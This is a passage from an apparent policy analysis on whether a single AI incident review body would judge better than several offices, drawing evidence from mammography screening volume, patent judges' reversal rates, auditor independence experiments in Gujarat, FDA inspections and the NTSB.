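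The English data had no follow-up for interval cancers, so the steady detection rate doesn't rule out that busy readers miss more cancers. There is one indirect sign that they miss fewer. Two people read every English mammogram, and Cornford and colleagues counted the cancers that the first reader missed and the second caught. There were 0.97 per 1,000 women when the first reader handled 2,000 cases a year, and 0.46 when the first reader handled 15,000. In many centres, though, the second reader can see the first one's opinion and may hesitate to overrule a busy colleague, which would also lower the figure.

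Nearly a third of the readers were advanced practitioners, radiographers who have completed an accredited course in reading mammograms but have no medical degree. Their recall and detection rates did not differ detectably from those of consultant radiologists. If incident review is similar, a new body could train some of its reviewers instead of competing with AI companies to hire all of them.

Norwegian researchers led by Solveig Roth Hoff found much the same pattern, but with a drop in detection at very large caseloads. They studied 121 radiologists and 2.3 million examinations from 2006 to 2016, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume*. Between 100 and 10,000 readings a year, sensitivity rose slightly with caseload, from 87% to 90%, and the false alarm rate fell from 5.3% to 3.6%. The detection rate was stable over that range, going from 4.9 to 4.7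 cancers per 1,000 examinations, but it was only 3.9 at 18,000 readings a year. Hoff's team concluded that performance is best between 4,000 and 10,000 readings a year.

Fatigue and time pressure might explain the drop, as *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists’ preferences* suggests. But only a few Norwegian radiologists read more than 10,000 mammograms a year, so the drop may reflect those individuals more than their workload. Cornford and colleagues found no such drop in England at up to 15,000 a year.

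The largest US study of its time followed 120 radiologists who read 783,965 screening mammograms. *Time to raise how many mammograms radiologists must read* (2011), published by the research team's own Group Health Research Institute, reports that radiologists who read more mammograms had fewer false alarms without missing more cancers. Detection was highest among radiologists for whom at least one in five mammograms was diagnostic, meaning it followed up a symptom or an earlier suspicious image. Those radiologists might learn more about what real cancers look like. An AI incident review office that split its staff into people who sort reports and people who investigate them could lose a similar benefit.

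The US team also simulated higher minimum caseloads. Requiring at least 1,000 screening mammograms a year, about twice the current minimum, would spare more than 71,000 women a false alarm each year, and requiring 1,500 would spare more than 117,000. But 38% of the radiologists in the study read fewer than 1,500 mammograms a year. If many of them stopped, some women might find it harder to get screened.

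Differences between countries are larger than any of these effects. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm (2019) point out in *Optimizing Breast Cancer Screening Programs* that US and Canadian readers typically recall 9–10% of women, compared with about 4% in Hoff's study. They attribute this gap to legal risk, habit, training and the example of colleagues. American doctors have no concrete incentive to recall fewer women, and they may fear a lawsuit over a missed cancer. In *Cross-Atlantic differences in reading the same breast screening cases*, 16 British and 16 American radiologists judged identical images. The British correctly cleared 89% of the healthy cases and the Americans 80%, although the Americans had worse monitors. Among the Americans, those who read at least 5,000 cases a year did no better than the rest. Government penalties for missing an AI failure may likewise affect the number of false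 alarms more than reviewers' experience does.

None of these researchers could assign caseloads at random. Cornford and colleagues note that managers may encourage the more accurate readers to take on more work, which would be another case of selective referral. They add that busy readers have longer sessions, and that readers seem to raise fewer false alarms as a session goes on. If so, a reader with few cases could get part of the benefit by saving them up and reading them together. The mammography evidence includes nothing like the Swedish clinic closures, so how much of the difference comes from practice remains uncertain.

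### Giving everyone the same mammograms

Case mix is easy to rule out by giving every radiologist the same mammograms. Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008), in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, gave the same 200 to 28 Spanish radiologists. Thirty of the women had cancer. The screening programme had unnecessarily recalled 60 of the other 170, so the set was much harder than ordinary work.

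The 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms correctly cleared 66% of the healthy women, compared with 56% for the seven who did not. The routine readers caught 85% of the cancers and the others 84%. Among the routine readers, those who read more than 5,000 mammograms a year did not do significantly better than those who read fewer. Regular practice seems to have helped, but the sample was small, and the routine readers may have had more talent for the job or more interest in it.

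A much larger set of tests gives a more favourable picture of practice. In *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances*, Gandomkar, Lewis and colleagues (2022) collected results from 905 doctors. Most either worked for Australia's or New Zealand's screening programmes or belonged to no programme. Each read at least one set of 60 cases, 20 of them with cancer, and had to mark where the cancer was.

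| Cases read a week | Sensitivity | Cancers marked in the right place | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 76% | 59% | 71% |
| 20–50 | 84% | 69% | 71% |
| 51–100 | 82% | 68% | 77% |
| 101–150 | 85% | 76% | 77% |
| 151–200 | 85% | 76% | 77% |
| Over 200 | 86% | 77% | 78% |

Most of the gain in sensitivity came by 20 to 50 cases a week, or very roughly 1,000 to 2,500 a year. Most working screening readers handle more than that, which may be why studies of them rarely find any gain. The ability to mark the right place on the image kept improving at higher caseloads. Doctors with few cases often flagged the right woman but pointed to the wrong part of the image. An incident reviewer can make the same kind of error by correctly calling an event serious but blaming the wrong cause, so practice might improve judgment more than detection.

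These are raw averages, and the nine test sets differed in difficulty. After adjusting for other differences, Gandomkar and colleagues still found that doctors with higher caseloads were more likely to have above-average scores. The doctors' caseloads weren't randomly assigned, and they may read mammograms differently in a test, when no patient's health depends on the answer.

### Why practice cuts false alarms more than misses

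In Norway's screening programme, women recalled for further tests have them a median of 15 days after the mammogram. If a biopsy is needed, the result typically takes another six days. Radiologists can therefore find out within about a month whether their suspicion was right. A cancer they miss may be found up to two years later, at another clinic or at the next screening. Norway's cancer registry sends each centre a list of these missed cancers to re-examine only once a year.

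Feedback on false alarms and missed cancers differs in amount as well as speed. In the table for 10,000 women, readers would get 267 corrections for false alarms and 20 for possible misses, many of which no one could have prevented. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm suggest that readers may learn to find cancers and to clear healthy women through separate processes. Follow-up tests and discussion with colleagues teach them mainly about false alarms.

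The Spanish test fits this explanation. Radiologists who followed up the women they recalled had 1.37 times the odds of correctly clearing a healthy woman, but no better odds of detecting a cancer. Only three of the 21 routine readers did not get such feedback, so this is weak evidence for an explanation that seems sensible.

Experience may also change how readily a reader flags a mammogram as suspicious. Molins and colleagues found that radiologists over 45 cleared 68% of healthy women and caught 81% of cancers, while younger ones cleared 58% and caught 90%. The older radiologists seem to have accepted more missed cancers in return for fewer false alarms, with no gain in overall accuracy. *Initial interpretation scores of screening mammograms and cancer detection in BreastScreen Norway* (Hovda, Sagstad and colleagues, 2024) found that radiologists give more examinations the lowest suspicion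 score as their total experience grows. In Hoff's study, sensitivity was 89% for radiologists who had read 500 mammograms for the programme and 85% for those who had read 180,000, though the more experienced group found more cancers per 1,000 women.

Some of the improvement is probably skill. If English readers with large caseloads were simply more reluctant to recall women, they should have found fewer cancers, and they did not. Even so, an AI review office whose false alarms fell year after year would need separate evidence about the problems it missed before claiming better judgment.

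### When real problems are rare

People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists first saw this in laboratory tasks, and Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested it on expert radiologists at an urban hospital in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the hospital's ordinary screening work, slowly enough that cancer did not become noticeably more common. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the images showed cancer. The experts missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in ordinary work than in that session.

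The images were the same, so case mix can't explain the difference. Sets with many cancers, like those of Molins and Gandomkar, therefore probably make readers look more sensitive than they are in ordinary work.

Concentrating incident review would not by itself raise the share of reports that describe serious failures. If one report in 50 describes a grave problem when six offices share the work, the same will be true when a single office does all of it. GovAI's proposal to require reports of near misses would bring in more cases to learn from, but could also make grave ones a smaller share of the total. Screening reports first and forwarding only the suspicious ones would help the investigators, but the screeners would still be searching for something rare.

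### Two readers and a consensus meeting

Norway has two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Each gives a score from 1 to 5, and if either gives 2 or more, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman. *Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009) analysed 1,033,870 of these screenings, which found 5,611 cancers. For 1,326 of the cancers (23.6%), only one radiologist had given a score of 2 or more.

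The meetings dismissed 40,312 of the cases that at least one reader had flagged. In 117 of those, the woman later developed an interval cancer. From these counts one can work out roughly what other rules would have done, assuming that radiologists would have flagged the same women under each:

| Who decides | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| One average reader | 4.8% | 4,948 |
| Both readers must flag | 2.1% | 4,285 |
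| Either reader may flag | 7.4% | 5,611–5,728 |
| Consensus meeting (the actual rule) | 3.5% | 5,611 |

Two readers and a meeting found 13% more cancers than one average reader would have, with about a quarter fewer recalls. In the earlier calculation, two reviewers could reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. The meeting avoids this trade-off by adding a third judgment on only the 7.4% of cases that at least one reader flagged. The comparison slightly overstates the system's advantage, because a radiologist who knew that no meeting would follow might flag fewer women.

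Consensus also makes up for much of what inexperienced readers lack. These are Hoff's estimates of how often radiologists in Norway raised a false alarm, before and after the meeting:

| Mammograms read for the programme so far | False alarms before the meeting | False alarms after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| 20,000 | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| 100,000 | 3.2% | 2.2% |

Before the meeting, the newest readers raised more than twice as many false alarms as the most experienced ones in the table. Afterwards, the gap was half a percentage point. This is some of the best evidence against relying on experience alone in incident review, because several offices of ordinary reviewers might get most of the benefit by discussing disputed cases together. They would still need some experienced people at the meeting.

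The Norwegian counts can also be used to test how well the overlap between two reviewers' lists predicts what both have missed. Two lists of about 4,948 cancers each, with 4,285 in common, imply a total of at most 5,714, so both readers would have missed only about 100. Yet nearly 1,700 women whom neither reader had flagged developed interval cancers. The estimate was about right if only 8% of those cancers were visible on the mammogram, as in Norway's 2024 re-examination, but too low by a factor of eight if half were visible.

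A second reader can miss the same cancer as the first reader or dismiss a correct warning. Both happened in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, where AI served as a first reader. Second readers missed 45 cancers. The first reader had also missed 32 of them, and the AI had correctly flagged the other 13, but the second reader dismissed those flags. Most of the cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries. This is consistent with the correlated errors described earlier.

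### How many cases it takes to judge a reader

The median US radiologist finds 4.4 cancers per 1,000 screening mammograms, and the lowest tenth find fewer than 2.4. In *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014) calculated how many readings are needed to tell these groups apart. They counted a radiologist's performance as adequate only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the detection rate lay at or above 2.4. A radiologist with an observed rate of 4.4 needs 2,770 readings to meet that standard. For the recall rate, where the median is 9.7% and the limit is 16.8%, 120 readings are enough.

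The two numbers differ so much because recalls are common and cancers are rare. At a detection rate of 4.4 per 1,000, a radiologist finds only about 12 cancers in 2,770 mammograms. Even that many readings won't always be enough, because a radiologist whose true rate is the median will find fewer than 12 about half the time by chance, and their performance will still look uncertain.

US radiologists read 1,777 screening mammograms a year on average, which is often too few to judge a radiologist's cancer detection rate from one year's results. Burnside and colleagues studied four radiologists over three years. Of the 12 yearly detection rates, five showed adequate performance and seven were inconclusive. Two of the four radiologists had a year below the accepted minimum, which could have put them into a retraining programme. With all three years combined, all four were adequate. However, combined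 results are a weaker measure of a radiologist's current skill.

For any reviewer of rare events, the number of real problems matters more than the number of cases. If serious hidden failures turned up in 4.4% of AI incident reports, ten times the rate of cancer, the same calculation would require about 280 reports. An office that reviews 60 reports a year would need more than four years to reach that number, while six offices that review ten a year would each need 28 years. A central body is therefore easier to evaluate, which is an advantage even if it is no better at the work. But the calculation also requires a benchmark for how many failures a competent reviewer should find, and nobody has one for AI incidents.

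Comparing two good reviewers is harder still. By the earlier estimate, telling a 20% miss rate from a 30% one takes about 290 known problems for each reviewer. At Norway's cancer rate, a reader would have to read about 35,000 mammograms to see 290 cancers, which would take seven years at 5,000 a year.

Rosenberg and Seidenwurm recommend training readers and checking their detection by adding known cancers to routine screening or by giving readers special sets with many cancers. A special set is quicker, but the experiment by Evans and colleagues suggests that it would make reviewers look better than they are. The constructed incidents suggested earlier would give a more realistic test if they were mixed into the ordinary caseload and stayed rare, but this would be slow. Mixing in 100 cases took nine months at an urban hospital.

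## Inspectors, auditors and judges: does experience improve their decisions?

A higher court regularly checks the decisions of American patent judges, a check that most AI incident reviewers lack. In most patent lawsuits, the trial judge has to decide the meaning of the words that define the invention, a step called claim construction. If the losing side appeals, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, examines the question afresh. Trial judges are mostly generalists without scientific training, and they have to understand unfamiliar technology with help from parties who each want a particular answer. An incident reviewer may similarly depend on a developer's engineers.

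### Patent judges with more practice

Schwartz (2008), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, collected the 952 claim construction appeals that the Federal Circuit decided between April 1996 and June 2007. For each of 453 trial judges, he counted how often the court had already reviewed their claim constructions. If judges learned from these reviews, the court should have reversed them less often as reviews accumulated. The table counts a case as reversed if the court overturned it, set it aside or sent it back because of a claim construction error.

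| Judge's earlier appeals | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 453 | 29.6% |
| 1 | 197 | 27.4% |
| 2 | 106 | 30.2% |
| 3 | 56 | 28.6% |
| 4 | 30 | 50.0% |
| 5 or more | 72 | 27.8% |

The reversal rate was 26% for judges with up to ten patent lawsuits and 27% for those with more than 150. The rate did not trend downward with experience, and the differences between the experience groups are not statistically significant. Judges also did no better after their first reversal.

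These results don't rule out a benefit from practice. In the group with at least five earlier appeals, the court reversed 20 of 72 cases, a rate with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 38%. Practice therefore probably didn't halve the reversal rate, but a gain like the one in Swedish cancer surgery, about 8% for each doubling of volume, would be too small to detect here. Judges averaged only 2.3 appeals in 11 years, so few had much practice to learn from. Schwartz also classified judges by all the patent lawsuits they received from 1995 to 2005, so a ruling from a judge's first year on the job could count as the work of an experienced judge.

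Schwartz suggested three explanations for the lack of improvement: claim construction may have no definite answer, trial judges may be unable or unwilling to learn it, or the Federal Circuit may teach it badly. The third would fit Kahneman and Klein's view that expertise requires, among other things, rapid and clear feedback, because the Federal Circuit almost never reviews a claim construction before the trial court has finished with the case, and its own judges disagree about the method. One trial judge, Marsha Pechman, said the high reversal rate made her think "you might as well throw darts". Kimberly Moore, another patent scholar whom Schwartz cites, doubted that interpreting one patent makes the next any easier.

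Later work found some benefit from experience. Kesan and Ball (2011), in *Judicial Experience and the Efficiency and Accuracy of Patent Adjudication*, studied patent cases filed between 1995 and 2003 and adjusted for differences between court districts. A judge who had handled 21 patent cases in the previous three years finished a case about a month sooner than a judge who had handled one, or about 10% of the median case length of nine or ten months. Experienced judges did not seem to save this time by pushing parties to settle, and there was weak evidence that more of their cases ended in a ruling.

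Kesan and Ball also examined 809 appealed rulings and concluded that experience may make judges less likely to be reversed on claim construction. They considered the case for a specialised patent trial court "real but moderate". For incident review, the gain in speed might matter as much as any gain in accuracy, because other developers can't fix a shared weakness until somebody explains it.

### Judges who specialise

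In 2011, Congress set up a ten-year pilot programme in 14 districts to build expertise by sending more patent cases to judges who volunteered for them. *Specialized Trial Courts in Patent Litigation* (Semet, 2019) analysed 434 appealed decisions in cases filed during the programme's first five years. The Federal Circuit completely overturned about 15% of these decisions. After adjustment for the technology, the legal issue and other differences, judges in the programme did no better on appeal than judges outside it.

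The estimate is imprecise, however. Semet's main model implies that the odds of a complete reversal were 0.89 times as high for judges in the programme as for others, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.36 to 2.2, which includes both a large benefit and substantial harm. The model also adjusted for how many patent cases each judge had received, which might remove part of the benefit of practice. But matching similar cases inside and outside the programme also showed no significant difference.

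Judges who volunteer for patent cases presumably like them and may be better at them, so selection should have made the programme look better. But their court records were longer, which suggests they also received more complex cases, and that would have made the programme look worse. Semet adjusted for complexity using a count of documents, which is a crude measure.

Full-time specialists have not clearly done better. The International Trade Commission, a federal agency, has its own judges for patent disputes over imports, and lawyers widely regard them as experts. Schwartz, in *Courting specialization*, found no evidence that they interpreted patent claims more accurately than ordinary trial judges. According to the patent blog Written Description (2011), a working paper by W. Michael Schuster found no advantage for judges with a science or engineering degree, but Schuster could find only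 19 decisions by eight such judges.

The pilot programme may have had benefits that reversal rates don't capture. According to Jinhwan Kim's *The Innovation Consequences of Judicial Efficiency*, companies based in counties covered by the programme increased their patent-based innovation by 6–7% relative to companies elsewhere. Part of the increase came from companies patenting what they had previously kept as trade secrets. This suggests that companies valued the programme, perhaps because it sped up cases, but they can prefer a court for reasons other than its accuracy.

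### What a reversal measures

All these studies of accuracy count a reversal as a mistake by the trial judge, and they include only cases that were appealed. Suppose a new judge gets 20 of 100 rulings wrong, and the losers appeal all 20 of those and 40 of the correct ones. An appeal court that makes no mistakes will reverse 20 of 60, or a third. Suppose an experienced judge gets only ten of 100 wrong, but the judge's reputation discourages most losers from appealing, so they appeal those ten and only 20 of the correct rulings. The reversal rate is again a third, although the experienced judge makes half as many mistakes.

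Schwartz thought that bias in which cases are appealed was a smaller problem in patent law than elsewhere. A patent lawsuit can cost millions of dollars before trial, so an appeal is cheap by comparison, and the Federal Circuit gives trial judges' claim constructions no special deference. Still, his checks suggested a slight bias in which cases reached the court. Judges can also influence which cases are appealed by pressing the parties to settle, and one judge told a legal magazine that the way to avoid reversal was to do nothing until the parties settled.

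Reversal rates also depend on which cases researchers count. The Federal Circuit can affirm a decision in a single word, without giving reasons, and it did so in 206 of Schwartz's 952 cases. The reversal rate is 30% with those cases included and would be about 38% without them. *Empirical Analyses of Judicial Opinions* (2016) traces differences between published reversal rates to choices like this.

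Trial judges who sit temporarily on the Federal Circuit, helping to decide appeals from other judges' rulings, provide the clearest sign that reversals measure something besides error. Lemley and Miller's *If You Can't Beat 'Em, Join 'Em* found that after these judges sat on the court, it reversed their claim constructions about half as often as before. Written Description (2014) reports reversal rates of 15.7% for judges who had taken part in a claim construction appeal there and 33.1% for those who had never sat on the court. Semet found a similar pattern across patent law generally. Judges who had sat on the Federal Circuit were 11% less likely to have a decision completely overturned, while the number of patent cases a judge had received made no detectable difference.

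Lemley and Miller think judges who had sat on the appeal court were later overturned less often because the appeal judges came to trust colleagues they knew, rather than because a short spell with the experts teaches more than years of practice. The effect seemed to persist even for judges who had sat there without hearing a claim construction appeal, though there were few of them. If Lemley and Miller are right, an independent second review can weaken when the two reviewers get to know each other. An AI review agency that exchanged staff with the body checking its work might have fewer of its findings overturned without becoming any more accurate.

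The reversal rate can also change because the higher court changes. In Phillips v. AWH Corp. (2005), the Federal Circuit tried to clarify how judges should interpret patents. The share of claim construction appeals that ended in reversal fell from 42% in 2004 to 19% in 2006. Many of the rulings the court reviewed in 2006 must have predated Phillips, so trial judges can't have become twice as accurate by following that decision. The appeal judges had probably become more willing to accept trial judges' interpretations, or the mix of cases had changed.

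### One court for all patent appeals

Congress concentrated patent appeals in one court in 1982, when it created the Federal Circuit to hear appeals that had previously gone to regional courts. According to Kesan and Ball, each of its judges sees about 40 patent cases a year, while 40% of the trial judges in their data had only about one. If volume alone produced good judgment, Federal Circuit judges should have good judgment in patent cases.

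Sending every appeal to one court did not make the decisions uniform. The court usually hears cases in panels of three. R. Polk Wagner and Lee Petherbridge, whose research Schwartz describes, found that its judges followed two approaches to claim construction and that the choice of panel significantly affected the result. Other researchers found that the judges voted in much the same way on whether patents were valid, so the disagreement may not extend to every question. If an AI review agency had several investigating teams, the verdict a company received might similarly depend on which team investigated.

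The court can correct such differences by having all its judges rehear a case together. *Revisiting the Federal Circuit En Banc* describes a significant shift in how the court uses this power and considers whether the court needs to revive its earlier practice. A single review body could also have all its members rehear a sample of cases. This would expose disagreements between teams, but not mistakes that everyone shares.

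Finding those shared mistakes is harder because no other appeal court hears the same kind of case. The Supreme Court can reverse the Federal Circuit, and had done so five times in 2014 by the time Managing IP published *Things are not as bad as they seem at the Federal Circuit*. But the justices take very few patent cases, and rarely choose one unless they strongly expect to reverse it, so the reversals are weak evidence about the court's other decisions. They can't settle whether critics were right to accuse the Federal Circuit, as they long had, of favouring patent holders and being too close to patent lawyers.

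The trial judges' record is easier to study because hundreds of them do similar work and one court reviews them all. If Congress had also concentrated trials in a single court, researchers could not have compared experienced judges with inexperienced ones across the country.

### Large auditors and central medical examiners

Research on financial auditing shows that a reviewer can easily seem better than others because it has better clients. The four largest accounting firms have more resources and experience than smaller firms, and their clients' accounts tend to score better on standard measures of quality. But they also audit most of the biggest companies, which differ from small ones in many ways.

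In *Can Big 4 versus Non-Big 4 Differences in Audit-Quality Proxies Be Attributed to Client Characteristics?*, Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang (2011) matched clients of the four largest audit firms with similar clients of smaller ones. They found no significant difference in unusual accounting adjustments, the return that investors required, or the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. In *Does Auditor Industry Specialization Improve Audit Quality?*, Minutti-Meza (2013) similarly found that audits by industry specialists looked no better than other auditors' once the clients were similar, especially in size.

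These measures are indirect, since researchers rarely know which accounts are wrong. Matching also leaves out the largest companies if no similar company uses a small auditor, and a big firm's experience may matter most in those audits. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether large auditors are better at very complicated work. But the studies are a good reason not to judge an AI auditor by how few problems turn up at its clients, because a firm that audits only careful developers will have a good record even if its audits add nothing.

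Comparisons of how US states investigate deaths have a different problem, which is that centralised and local systems also differ in medical training. Some states have a central medical examiner's office run by doctors, while others leave the work to county coroners, who are often elected and may have no medical training. Warner, Paulozzi and colleagues (2013), in *State Variation in Certifying Manner of Death and Drugs Involved in Drug Intoxication Deaths*, found that death certificates were more likely to name the drug involved in states with a centralised medical examiner system.

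Naming the drug on a death certificate is a useful improvement, because officials can't spot a new drug epidemic if the certificates say only "overdose". However, central offices differ from county coroners in medical training, caseload and often access to laboratories, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. A certificate that names a drug may also name the wrong one. A government could require AI incident investigators to be qualified without moving every case to one office.

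### Inspectors who return to the same plant

Experience can also mean knowing one site well. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, tested whether this helps US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigators who inspect medical device factories. They followed factories over seven years to see whether a bad inspection result predicted a later product recall.

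The result of an FDA investigator's first inspection of a medical device plant was a good predictor of recalls, but the results of later inspections by the same investigator were not. The risk of a recall was 21% higher after the same person's second inspection and 57% higher after the third, according to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA*. George Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma, in *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), that the risk rose regardless of what the investigator concluded. He and his colleagues suspect that investigators become complacent and that plants relax their standards once they know who is coming.

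Recalls are a better test than the number of violations an inspector records. Ball told Cutting Tool Engineering, in *UI study*, that a fall in violations might mean that the plant has improved or that the inspector has become more lenient. Recalls are harder to manipulate, but companies start most of them, so a conscientious company may recall more products than a careless one.

The larger increase depends on relatively few visits. The study's appendix lists 3,197 first visits by an investigator to a plant and 1,285 second visits, but only 171 third visits. The FDA also did not assign investigators at random. If it tended to send the same investigator back to plants it was already worried about, those plants would have more recalls whoever inspected them. That could explain the higher risk, but it doesn't easily explain why the inspection results stopped predicting recalls.

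The FDA evidence concerns familiarity with a particular plant. It does not suggest that inspecting many different plants makes investigators worse, but it is a reason not to assign each AI incident investigator permanently to one developer. An investigator who knows a company's logs and engineers may work faster, as the research on heart surgeons suggested, but may also become less likely to notice or report problems.

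A central agency with 30 investigators could easily rotate them between developers. Separate offices could exchange cases, but this would be harder if each had authority over only one state or company. This is a modest argument for a larger body, or at least for a shared pool of investigators. One compromise would be to pair an investigator who knows the developer with one who has never worked on its incidents.

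### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. The factories chose and paid the auditors themselves. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system for two years.

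Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning the factory, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, auditors earned more if their results matched the repeat measurements more closely. The other factories continued to hire their own auditors.

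Under the old system, most audit reports were false. Auditors hired by the factories reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particulates, an important air pollutant, but the back-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors often reported readings slightly below the limit, which made a factory look legal without looking suspiciously clean. The table shows the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

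| How the factory got its auditor | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Received an auditor paid from the central pool | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also polluted less, mainly because the dirtiest ones cut their emissions. Those factories risked the most from honest reports, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. The share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly, because many of the dirtiest factories improved but still exceeded the limits.

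Better auditors can't explain the whole result, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard when the researchers had assigned and paid them. Their experience was the same under both systems, which differed in whom the firms had to please and whether anyone might check their work.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence for independence, but almost no evidence on whether concentration builds skill. The researchers centralised the assignment, payment and checking of auditors, while the audits remained spread across 42 firms in the first year and 34 in the second. They did not test whether giving auditors larger caseloads improved their work. A single audit agency might have done equally well if it were independent of the factories, or badly if factory owners could influence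 its staff.

The experiment also can't show which part of the package mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of it. Readings rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. There was also tentative evidence that the back-checks helped. Audit firms whose work had recently been checked became more accurate even at factories that still hired them directly, perhaps because they realised someone might check those audits too.

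Gujarat already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of any auditor who filed a false report. False reporting was still widespread. The kind of rotation the FDA study supports may therefore do little good while a company can choose an equally accommodating replacement.

The same danger would exist under Illinois's audit law if AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. A public office could assign the auditors, collect the fees and recheck a sample of the audits, while several firms carried them out. Rechecking would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. Anyone rechecking an AI audit would need access to the same version of the model, and some questions, such as whether a developer's safeguards are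 adequate, can't be settled by comparing measurements.

India has since adopted part of this arrangement nationally. Its Environment Audit Rules of 2025 require auditors to be assigned to projects at random, according to TaxTMI. A single agency certifies the auditors and monitors their performance, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But individual auditors and private firms still do the audits.

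## Accident investigation boards: what comparisons of their work show

Several advocates of an independent AI investigator model it on transport accident boards, which are also the closest existing example of concentrated review. The boards have worked for decades, but there is little research on whether their findings are correct. There is usually nothing to check those findings against, whereas patent judges' decisions can be compared with appeal rulings and mammogram readings with later diagnoses.

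### How the NTSB works

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and selected accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. Congress set it up in 1967. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, legislators expected a single organisation with a clear mission to do more for safety than separate agencies for each kind of transport. At first the board was part of the Department of Transportation, which also regulates transport. Congress made it fully separate in 1974 because an accident can expose the regulator's own failings.

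The president nominates the NTSB's five members and the Senate confirms them. Staff gather the evidence and write a report, which normally states the accident's "probable cause" and may add contributing factors. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in 2024, the NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequately training and overseeing its factory workers, and listed weak enforcement by the FAA as a contributing factor. A report may also recommend that companies, regulators, states or trade associations make changes.

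The NTSB can't make anyone follow its recommendations. It has no power to regulate transport or start enforcement action, though it does hear appeals from pilots and mechanics whom the FAA has penalised. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) attributes the agency's influence to a reputation for being objective and thorough.

The practice of separating accident investigation from blame is older than the NTSB. Stoop and Kahan explain in *Flying is the safest way to travel* (2005) that aviation needed lessons quickly and could not wait for courts to decide who was liable. Countries therefore came to hold two inquiries after a crash, a technical one into causes and a judicial one into responsibility.

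### Caseload and outside help

In the year to September 2025, the NTSB opened 1,185 domestic aviation cases. Its aviation office had the equivalent of 118 full-time staff, including writers and administrators, so there were about ten new cases per full-time position. Across all kinds of transport, the board takes on more than 1,300 domestic cases a year and helps with about 450 foreign ones. It had 416 employees at the end of September 2025, down from 445 in the previous financial year.

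Very few of these cases get a full investigation. The NTSB sorts aviation cases into four classes of depth because many accidents have familiar causes, and investigating them in detail might not lead to new safety measures. A single investigator often handles the crash of a private plane, while a major accident gets a team of specialists in fields such as engines, air traffic control and human performance. In 2025 the five board members adopted 18 reports themselves and left the other 1,418 to staff, according to the NTSB. Only six of that year's 1,357 aviation reports led to new recommendations.

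The total therefore exaggerates how much practice the NTSB gets at hard cases. If a national AI body received a thousand reports a year, its investigators might similarly spend most of their time on events they already understood. Routine cases can still reveal patterns. Two of the NTSB's 2025 safety alerts each drew on several railway accidents. One alert was about conductors who rode on railcars while a locomotive pushed them, and the other was about workers who stepped onto the track near unsecured equipment. The NTSB publishes its investigations in a searchable database, so outsiders could have looked for the same patterns.

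Even an agency the size of the NTSB can't do everything the law requires of it. A 20-page appendix to its annual report lists pipeline, railway and transit investigations that it did not complete. *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study that the NTSB commissioned from the research organisation RAND, had warned about the agency's workload a quarter of a century earlier.

RAND was also concerned about the party system, under which organisations involved in an accident, such as the airline and the aircraft's manufacturer, give the NTSB technical help. NTSB specialists lead the technical groups, and only the NTSB may release information about the investigation. But a manufacturer that expects lawsuits has a stake in the findings, so RAND recommended that the NTSB make more use of experts who don't. An AI incident body would probably depend even more on the developer, because often only the developer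 has the model and the logs, while crash investigators can take wreckage to their own laboratory.

Investigators can also share a central laboratory and still reach their own conclusions. Few laboratories in the world can recover data from badly damaged flight recorders, and the NTSB runs one of them. Of the 478 recording devices it received in 2025, 38 were foreign. Several AI review bodies could likewise share a secure facility for rerunning models.

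International aviation spreads accident review across many countries. Under Annex 13 to the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated or built the aircraft can take part. The NTSB assigned representatives to 455 foreign investigations in the year to September 2025, and it comments on some draft reports before other countries publish them. These comments provide some of the benefit of a second review, although the NTSB has usually helped with the investigation and often represents the country that built the plane or its engines. The industry became very safe with common rules and many national investigators, which is relevant when people cite aviation as a reason to have a single AI investigator.

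### What three Scandinavian boards blamed

Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, compared how three national boards in Scandinavia explained railway accidents. They used all the boards' railway reports from 2008 and 2009, except those on trams, subways and general themes, which left 35. One of the two researchers picked out every sentence in each report's analysis section that described a cause, meaning something necessary but not sufficient for the accident.

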